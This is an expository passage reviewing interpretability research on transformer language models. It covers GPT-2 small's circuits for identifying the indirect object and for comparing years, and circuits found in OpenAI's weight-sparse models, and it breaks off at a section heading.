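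To find what directs the name movers' attention, the team patched the paths into their queries and identified the four inhibition heads. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, yet their output reflects the position of the first. Earlier heads must therefore have moved that information to the second "John". The team identified these as the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching the paths into the inhibition heads' values.

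Tests on repeated sequences of random tokens supported several of these labels outside the task. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attended to earlier copies of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 behaved as induction heads. Head 0.10 failed its test, and it seems to attend to an earlier copy mainly when the token is a name.

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the recipient's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value. All the MLP blocks stayed active in this test. The score is also a poor guide to which heads belong in the circuit, because a 13-head version without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's score. Tests that remove parts of the circuit support including the other heads, but even the 26-head version fails the hardest of these tests.

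### Two things called inhibition

"Inhibition" can mean changing which tokens another head attends to, or lowering a token's logit directly. The toy copying head from the previous section shows the effect of changing attention. It favoured neither name when it split its attention evenly between them, but put "Mary" 3.65 logits ahead when the raw attention scores were 3 for "Mary" and 1 for "John".

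An inhibition head changes the attention scores of a later copying head. If "John" and "Mary" both start with a score of 3 and the inhibition head's output lowers the score for "John" to 1, the copying head shifts from attending equally to both names to attending mostly to "Mary". The inhibition head does not change either name's logit directly, so its effect depends entirely on the copying head reading its output.

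A negative name mover lowers a name's logit directly. If it attends to "Mary" with weight 0.5, and its OV circuit has −2 on the diagonal, it lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1, regardless of where the copying heads attend. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers suppress the right name, unlike the inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong one.

### What the inhibition heads transmit

The inhibition heads' output could steer attention away from "John" by identifying either the name to avoid or the place to avoid, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate the two, the team ran the model on altered sentences, recorded the inhibition heads' outputs, and pasted these into the run on the original sentence. The table shows the average lead of the correct name in each condition, with an example sentence.

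| Source of the inhibition heads' output | Position signal | Token signal | Lead of correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Paul …, Paul gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| When Paul and Anna …, Paul gave | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
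| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

A sum of two effects fits these numbers well:

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The mean error is 7% of the original lead. Position has more than twice the weight of the token, so when the two conflict, the position signal determines the model's prediction. In the fourth row, the token signal still marks "John" as the name to avoid, but the position signal marks the first place, where "Mary" stands, so the model ranks "John" higher.

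The position signal comes largely from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Inverting the position in their outputs alone did at least 88% as much damage as patching the inhibition heads. Changing the names in those outputs while keeping the positions did less than 8% as much.

The position signal cannot be a count from the start of the sentence, because adding words there hardly changed the result. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name, and listed the question among the most interesting ones they left open. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, which are often easier to interpret than whole heads. In layer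 5, the three features that mattered most for the task responded to repeated names that had earlier stood just before or just after "and".

The team then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", and 93% of the lead remained. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Distance is therefore not the main cue. The remaining 43% could come from another cue, or the model might treat "alongside" as a weaker "and".

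The signal also depends on which name comes first. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced single prompts by finding which earlier outputs kept a head's attention on a given token, and along which directions of its QK matrix. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. Head 8.6 therefore inhibits "Jack" here by making "Kelly" the better match.

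That cue cannot identify a recipient who comes first, as Mary does. On such sentences, head 9.9 receives more general cues about parallel structure. The labels for these cues are only suggestive, because a language model both wrote and graded them, and 63% of the GPT-2 small labels passed a statistical test against random contexts. But the finding that head 9.9 receives different signals for the two orders does not depend on the labels.

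### Narrow channels between heads

The residual stream of GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers, and dozens of components write to it before the name movers read it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how a signal from one head reaches another through all this. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 simple pieces with the singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

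Piece *k* measures how much of the stream lies along the direction $u_k$, multiplies this by the strength $s_k$, and writes the result along the single direction $v_k$.

To find pairs of heads that communicate, they used a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the second matrix reads from the directions that the first one writes to. Scores for whole matrices were mostly noise, and heads known to interact did not reliably outscore random pairs. Scoring single pieces instead showed a clear pattern. When paired with name mover 9.9, one piece of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average piece. One piece also stood out in each of the other inhibition heads.

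Deleting such a piece from the weights tests whether the model uses it. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more attention head 9.9 gives to the recipient than to the first mention of the giver. Deleting the top-scoring piece of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though in head 7.3 it had little effect. One would expect modest reductions when four heads contribute to the inhibition.

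Researchers could also control the channel directly, by fixing an inhibition head's output at a chosen point on its line. For head 8.10, moving the point one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The point came from the head's weights and contained no information about the names, so the piece carries only a position signal.

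The effect on the model's answers was less complete. Swapping the channel's contents between pairs of closely matched sentences reduced the correct name's lead by 97.5% on average, but flipped the answer in only 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose flipped the answer in 45.1% of cases.

Merullo and colleagues then tested the channel on a second task, the Laundry List. A prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and it tends to answer with the last object. The inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects, much as they attend to the repeated name.

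With more than two objects, moving along one head's line only switched the name mover's attention between the first object and the last. The team therefore tried every combination of 21 values for each of three pieces, 9,261 settings in all, and recorded which object the name mover attended to most. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

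Holding the three pieces in the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model scores with four. The experimenters chose the region using the known answer, so the edited model was not better at working out which object was missing. The result shows that the channel can direct copying to a chosen place in a different task. But accuracy on long lists stayed low even with the right region supplied, which suggests that the channel can distinguish only a limited number of places.

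Other methods support part of this picture. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco, 2024) also found that the signals between heads in this circuit often occupy only a few singular vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead compared all 64 directions that one head writes to with all 64 that another reads from, ignoring their strengths. This measure also linked inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6. It found strong links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads too, where Merullo and colleagues had found no narrow channel, so that connection may be spread over many directions.

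### The heads that lower the right answer

The two negative name movers copy in reverse, lowering the scores of the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of these heads' OV matrices and repeated the copying test, the heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Removing both from the circuit raised the correct name's lead from 3.10 to 4.07. The team speculated that such heads help to limit the model's confidence in its predictions, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

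A head that looks harmful on one task may be useful on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on a large collection of web pages and concluded that its main job has three steps. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" because the residual stream at "and" already predicts that word. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

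The weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its own logit one of the ten that fall most. To test the attention step, the team used the direction that predicts a token as the query and compared it with the keys for every token. The token's own key scored highest in 95.7% of cases. The match was much less consistent when ordinary token representations were used for both the query and the keys, so the head does more than match a word with itself.

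To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version of it. For each attended token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept the output only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

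$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

$D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average shift when the head's whole direct effect on the output is replaced with its average, and $D_{\text{stripped}}$ is the shift with the stripped-down version. The share was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% when restricting only what the head writes, and 95.2% when restricting only which tokens it acts on. So most of the unexplained behaviour comes from what the head writes besides suppressing the attended token. The account also does not predict when the head will suppress a word, or how strongly.

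This explains why head 10.7 suppresses the correct name in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers strongly predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the text, and 10.7 suppresses confidently copied words whether or not they are right. On this task, the name movers are strong enough that the model still predicts "Mary".

The same account may apply to heads that seem to favour facts. When a prompt contains a false statement, some heads, including head 10.7, make the model more likely to give the true answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that these heads suppress copying in general, rather than false statements in particular. If so, they should also work against a true statement in the prompt. The paper reports signs that their ability to single out false statements is limited.

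McDougall and colleagues do not know why training produces such heads. One possibility is hedging, since head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident while most heads do the reverse. Another is that early components copy too readily and later heads correct them. A third is that the heads counter a tendency to predict the current word again, which GPT-2 may have because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. But the team also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which do not share the matrix, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

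The order in which copying and suppression develop during training fits the idea that suppression corrects copying. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters first favoured the repeated name and later developed suppression. In each finished model, the head that most suppressed the repeated name attended from the final position to that name's second occurrence, with average attention weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, respectively. GPT-2's inhibition heads attend in the same way. However, the experiment selected heads by their total effect on the choice of name, so it does not establish whether they redirect attention or directly lower the repeated name's logit.

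### What the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues could not explain why the inhibition heads at "to" attend to the second "John". No head significantly affected the inhibition heads' queries. Three heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) affected their keys, and the team guessed that these three strengthen the position signal.

The circuit does not describe what the MLP blocks do, which is a larger gap. Removing the first block made the model favour "John" instead. Removing any one later block had little effect, but removing all the later blocks changed the lead from 3.56 to −1.1, so they are essential as a group. The tracing method that Franco and colleagues use does not fill this gap because it stops at MLP blocks.

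The circuit also fails to explain most of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100,000 sentences, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of a sample of the sentences the model got right, but on 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit chose the correct name.

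Zhang and colleagues then searched for what was missing from the circuit and added 63 head-position pairs. On a new test set, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With comparable random additions, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and most of these involved the inhibition heads. The object, such as the drink that John gives, changed what the inhibition heads picked up from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues pasted only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model in 120 of the 137 cases. Replacing the object's information with that of "snack" restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed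 during this replacement, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The choice between two names thus depends partly on a word that should be irrelevant, and the team could not say which property of that word matters.

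## Do single neurons compute thresholds such as "greater than"?

The name circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, but the same model compares two numbers mainly in its MLP blocks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examines the individual neurons involved. The model's cutoff comes from adding up many neurons, each with a fixed pattern of effects on the output, and none of them compares the numbers on its own.

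### A task with a cutoff

The team gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is a two-digit number above 32. GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so it only has to supply the second half of the end year. The team left out common years such as 1700, which GPT-2 treats as single tokens. The noun in each sentence, such as "war", came from a list of 120 things that have a duration, including dynasties and pilgrimages.

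Let *s* be the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year *y*. Hanna and colleagues used two measures:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$$

If the model puts 85% of its probability on years after 32, 5% on years up to 32 and the rest on other tokens, the probability difference is 80%. However, a model that always answered "99" would score 100% on this measure without using the start year. The second measure, cutoff sharpness, is useful because it would be zero for that model at almost every start year.

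Across 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. The sharpness is low partly because the model spreads its probability over many valid years. Its top prediction was always valid. Probabilities dropped again 15 to 20 years after the start year, which may reflect how long wars and reigns last in the training text.

### From the start year to the cutoff

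The team used path patching to find the circuit, taking replacement values from the same sentences with the start year changed to end in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, including many wrong ones. Working back from the logits, they found that MLP blocks 8 to 11 mattered most. The blocks at the final "17" have no direct access to "32", so a small group of attention heads in layers 5 to 9 moves that information there.

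These heads attend from the final token to "32" and raise the logit of "32" above that of every other token. An induction head would do the same, because the final "17" repeats the "17" in "1732", which was followed by "32". Two heads in the group, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. With copying alone, the model would predict that the war ended in 1732, the year it began.

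The MLP blocks turn the copied year into a cutoff. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each block's output by the unembedding matrix to see which years' logits it raised. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raised those of roughly the first 50 years after it. MLP 8 showed no cutoff and acted mainly through the later blocks. Feeding it 01 reduced performance by 39% through those blocks, but by only 14% through its direct path to the logits. For MLP 10, the corresponding reductions were 16% and 56%.

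The team then ran the model with the true year carried along the circuit's paths and sentences starting in 01 used everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's, and the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. In the reverse test, the circuit received 01 and everything else received the true year. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to years that were too early. This is consistent with the circuit setting the cutoff, since GPT-2 concentrates its predictions in the years soon after the start year.

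### Why it takes several neurons

Let $d_u(y)$ be the amount that one unit of activation in neuron *u* adds to the logit of year *y*. Ignoring layer normalisation, the block's direct effect on that logit is

$$L(s, y) = \sum_u n_u(s)\, d_u(y)$$

Computing "greater than" requires a step that moves with the start year. A neuron's activation $n_u(s)$ depends on the start year, but its pattern $d_u$ does not, because its output vector is fixed. A neuron whose pattern steps up at 32 can make that step larger or smaller, but it cannot move the step to 57.

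Three hypothetical neurons are enough to build a "greater than" operation. Suppose a war can start in 25, 45 or 65, and the possible answers are 15, 35, 55 and 75.

| Neuron | Activation for start years 25, 45, 65 | Effect per unit on 15 | on 35 | on 55 | on 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | +1 |

For start year 45, neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, so the logit of 35 changes by 1 − 3 = −2. The same sum for every start year and answer gives:

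| Start year | 15 | 35 | 55 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 45 | −3 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| 65 | −3 | −5 | −3 | +5 |

The change from negative to positive moves with the start year. If nothing else affected the logits, softmax would put about 99% of the probability on valid answers in all three rows. Neuron A alone would fail for start year 65, because it would give 35, 55 and 75 about a third of the probability each. Increasing its activation would not help, because the three answers would still be tied.

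The real neurons behave less regularly. Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately and found that most had almost no effect on the task. Among the ten most important, one always favours later years, whatever the start year. Another does almost nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the rest. Added together, the ten give a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one, with a consistent rise just after the start year. Repeating the analysis of the top ten with path patching, which accounts for layer normalisation, changed only the size of the effects. The team also found that neurons in the other MLP blocks divide the computation in the same way.

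### Where the circuit carries over and where it misfires

A circuit for one sentence template might be useless for others, so Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts. When GPT-2 favoured larger numbers on a prompt, they gave the true number only to the original circuit and checked how much of this behaviour remained.

| Prompt, with 32 as an example | What GPT-2 favours | Part played by the year circuit |
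|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | later years | recovers 98.8% |
| The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | higher prices | recovers 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | higher numbers | recovers 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | later years, wrongly | recovers over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | higher numbers, wrongly | recovers over 90% |
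| 1732 is smaller than 17 | 32 again | GPT-2 uses other components |

On the list of numbers, GPT-2 also used MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding them raised recovery to 90.3%. The result for prices is more informative than the one for wars that started and ended because it shows that the circuit does not depend on words about time. But all three prompts repeat the first two digits of the number, so the heads can find the remaining digits in the same way.

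The failures show that the circuit can be active when the sentence calls for the opposite comparison. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, yet GPT-2 predicts a later year, using the same components. It also tends to continue short lists of random numbers upwards, again with this circuit. The tendency weakens as lists get longer, and by 20 numbers about half of its predictions are lower than the last number in the list. GPT-2 fails differently on "1732 is smaller than 17", where it does not use the circuit even though the circuit could supply a right answer.

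### Lookup or arithmetic?

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general arithmetic. The same mechanism works for wars and prices, so GPT-2 has not simply memorised whole sentences. But a general procedure for comparing numbers should also be able to produce smaller numbers, and GPT-2 failed at this. The circuit could be a lookup table, in which attention heads deliver the start year and MLP neurons raise the probability of the years that training has associated with it.

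The model represents numbers in an orderly way that arithmetic could use. When the team reduced the vectors entering the MLP blocks to the two directions along which they varied most, the start years lay in order along a curve. Much of this order was already in the token embeddings. However, removing those two directions hardly changed performance. When the team erased everything a linear function could extract about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The order therefore seems to explain only part of the ability, although information in a nonlinear form could survive this erasure.

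Later researchers looked for units that are easier to interpret than neurons. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output with only a few features active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained one for MLP 10 and ranked its features by how much they varied across start years. With up to about two dozen features, it outperformed the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature then sharply reduced performance, because that feature raised the scores of all years equally. Even without it, the transcoder did not match the full model, but a handful of features recovered most of the performance. The most important features respond to start years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow, much like the invented neurons above.

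Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer, to the whole of GPT-2 small. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, selected features that influenced the answer to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then measured their effects on the logits for other start years. The features it describes are of several kinds:

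- One favours years above about 60, almost regardless of the start year. In ordinary text, it responds to later dates, including one in Roman numerals.
- One affects the logits only for start years from 6 to 14, and raises answers from about 10 to 30. Another does so only for start year 11.
- One favours small numbers, which works against the task.
- One raises even answers after odd start years. In other texts, it is active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

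Goodfire notes that the narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table. But choosing features on a single prompt favours those tuned to that prompt's start year, so this selection cannot show how much of the circuit consists of such entries. Goodfire also found that many features' effects on the logits did not match the texts that activated them most. For example, the feature that affected the logits only for start year 11 was active before many other small numbers in ordinary text. How narrow a feature appears therefore depends on whether one examines its effects on the logits or the texts that activate it.

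Features tied to ranges suggest a coarse table with overlapping entries, which could work for start years that were rare in training. Models that do arithmetic have similar parts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) sorted important neurons by the simple rules they follow, such as responding when the result lies between 200 and 290, and described the whole as a "bag of heuristics". According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier studies found that removing such neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that these neurons may belong to circuits that process numbers digit by digit, with a range neuron reflecting one of the higher digits. If so, the apparent heuristics could be part of a more systematic procedure, but the evidence is preliminary.

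### Comparison in newer models

The year prompt does not suit every model. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), GPT-2 small scored 100% on it, while Llama-3-8B scored 0%. Llama splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so it had presumably never seen a year written as two two-digit tokens. Its score therefore doesn't measure whether it can compare numbers.

Models that complete the prompt correctly can still rely on different heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models that each use about a billion parameters per token, and all three gave a valid year 99.6% of the time. Xu then removed the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the final token to the start year. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 4.6 in OLMoE and 0.6 in OLMo. In OLMo, removing the heads still reduced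 the lead of valid years over invalid ones from 5.0 logits to about 3.

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) avoided the tokenisation problem by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, each at least 98% accurate. For each question, they swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer and patched activations between the two versions. Patching at the first digit of each number affected the answer in every model.

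In Qwen2.5-3b, patching two heads in layer 24 individually at the final position restored 37% and 20% of the difference between the two answers, compared with 7% for the next strongest head. The main direction of variation in each head's output separated "yes" questions from "no" questions. Adding this direction to the output shifted the model's preference steadily and often reversed its answer. The other three Qwen models also had one or two leading heads of this kind. In all four models, a plot of the two main directions in the residual stream did not separate the answers before the layer with those heads.

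The same kind of plot separated the answers several layers before the highest-scoring head in Gemma 2, and two layers before it in Llama 3. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over more components, and that good performance on the same task does not imply the same circuit. Their scores support the first conclusion better for Gemma than for Llama. Llama's top head restored 23% of the difference and its next head 9%, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7b, where the figures were 22% and 13%. The case for a difference between the model families therefore depends largely on the plots, which can miss a signal that lies outside the two main directions of the residual stream.

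Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, give reason to think that something of this kind happens in Qwen. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where the stream then contains the sum

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

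The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ mostly rise with the size of the numbers. Unlike Hanna and colleagues, this team could show that a direction representing number size affects the answer. For example, they took the value along one direction at the first number in a prompt with 60 and 10 and pasted it into a prompt with 3 and 10. If the patch succeeds, the model answers "3", because the model now treats the first number as the larger one but still reads its digits from the prompt. The patch succeeded in 94% of 400 tests.

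The neurons then compare the numbers in two stages. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range, while others mark which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results, and several respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively when it is smaller. A single neuron can therefore signal "greater than" across the whole range tested. This is possible because the question has only two outcomes, which one output pattern can represent by changing sign. GPT-2's year task, by contrast, needs a different pattern for each start year.

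The team identified 12 important neurons in the two layers. Holding them at their original values while patching the numbers considerably weakened the patch's effect. The team does not claim that the model needs these neurons, since it may have other ways to reach the answer. The comparison they describe is complete by layer 15, at the position of the second number. In Qwen2.5-7b, Bhardia and colleagues found their leading head in layer 18, at the final position. That head may be retrieving the result of a comparison that neurons have already made, although the two teams used different prompts and did not test this.

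## What do circuits look like in models trained to be legible?

GPT-2's circuits for names and years leave a lot unexplained, partly because nothing in GPT-2's training rewarded simple computation. In an ordinary (dense) model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of these connections missing. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw in full, and they include copying heads and a threshold.

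### Training and pruning a sparse model

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by larger language models. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and a zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the model. A separate dense table stored which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights did not need to.

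These models have so few connections that it is practical to describe their circuits in much smaller units than heads and MLP blocks. A node is one neuron or one channel. A channel is one number in a head's query, key or value vector, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find the circuit for a task, the team ran a search that switches nodes on and off to minimise

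$$\text{task loss} + c\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is switched off outputs its average over ordinary training text. The same nodes must serve every prompt and every token position, so the search cannot tailor the circuit to one sentence.

The team wrote 20small Python tasks, such as deciding whether a line ends in a colon, and pruned every model to the same loss on each task. When a sparse and a dense model predicted ordinary code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting a circuit from the full model ruined its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but worsened the model's predictions, while making the whole model larger improved the trade-off.

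A smaller circuit does not necessarily perform a simpler computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines image classifiers that had weights removed after training. At 90% sparsity, their circuits contained about one-ninth as many weights as the dense model's circuits, but made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights. OpenAI's models learn under the sparsity constraint from early in training, so they have more opportunity to develop a different structure. Determining whether they do requires examining what their circuits contain.

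### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. The token embeddings record double quotes in one residual channel and single quotes in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these channels. One, the quote detector, responds to either kind of quote. The other, the quote-type classifier, is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
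3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It finds the opening quote and copies its type to the final position.
4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

Suppose the classifier is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one. If the opening quote receives 95% of the attention, the head writes +0.95 or −0.95. This is a copying head in a slightly wider sense than the name movers in GPT-2, since it copies one property of a token, and later weights turn that property into a word.

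The head's query hardly depends on the text. When the team fixed the query at a constant value across ordinary training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they deleted the head's output. The circuit is easy to follow partly because the team's task uses opening tokens that combine a bracket with a quote, as in `("`, so the model doesn't need to work out whether a quote opens or closes a string.

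### Counting brackets with an average

Another task asks whether a list should end in "]" or "]]", which depends on whether it sits inside another list. The model could keep a count of open brackets, but attention weights sum to one, so a head naturally computes averages. The circuit uses two heads:

1. The embedding of "[" activates a few residual channels, which together serve as a bracket detector.
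2. A head in layer 2 spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket signal, and it writes this average to a single residual channel as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 reads that channel and acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, it promotes "]]".

The third step works because attention has somewhere else to go. Some of the team's models give each head a sink, an extra entry in the softmax with a fixed score $b$ and nothing to retrieve. If one text token has score $s$, its share of the attention is

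$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + e^b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-b)}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $s = b$. If the score is proportional to the average bracket signal $m$, so that $s = wm$, the head switches on around $m = b/w$, and a larger $w$ makes the switch more abrupt. One head is enough here because the cutoff is fixed, unlike GPT-2's cutoff for years, which is built from many MLP neurons because it has to move.

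An average also depends on how much text there is. The numbers below are invented, with $w = 100$ and $b = 15$, so the cutoff is 0.15.

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention to text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.007 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.993 | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 14 | 0.143 | 0.33 | ], wrongly |
| Still longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.007 | ], wrongly |
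| Flat list after a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | 0.84 | ]], wrongly |

A nested list of 20 tokens looks the same as a flat list of 10. If all $n$ tokens of the text share the score $s$, their combined attention follows the same curve with $s + \ln n$ in place of $s$, which helps a little in long texts. But going from 10 tokens to 20 adds only 0.69 to this sum, while halving the average subtracts 10.

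Both kinds of error appeared in the full, unpruned model. Long nested lists made it close only one bracket, and the errors tracked the activation of the depth channel. A code comment with an unmatched "[" made it close two brackets on a flat list. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the team predicted the failures from the circuit before finding them on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they average too but doesn't show that they use the same two heads.

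The diagram is still a simplification. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges. Part of what they left out repeats what earlier layers do. Layer 3 mostly amplifies the depth signal from layer 2. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a rescaled copy of that signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, while deleting the contribution raised it by 0.004.

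### Looking up a variable's type

In the third circuit, the model reads either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Later it has to continue the word "current" with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the name "current" onto the token that gives the type. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it against the copied name and retrieves the type.

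An induction head uses the same kind of match to find its source, but it would predict "set()" again. The layer 6 head instead fetches information about the variable, which helps the model choose a different next token. So even a model this small can use the same matching step for more than repetition.

The circuit uses seven query, key and value channels with 100 edges to the rest of the network. It is a partial explanation, and the team doubts that anyone would have found it without prompts designed for the task. OpenAI says such explanations still predict the model's behaviour.

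### Does pruning find circuits or create them?

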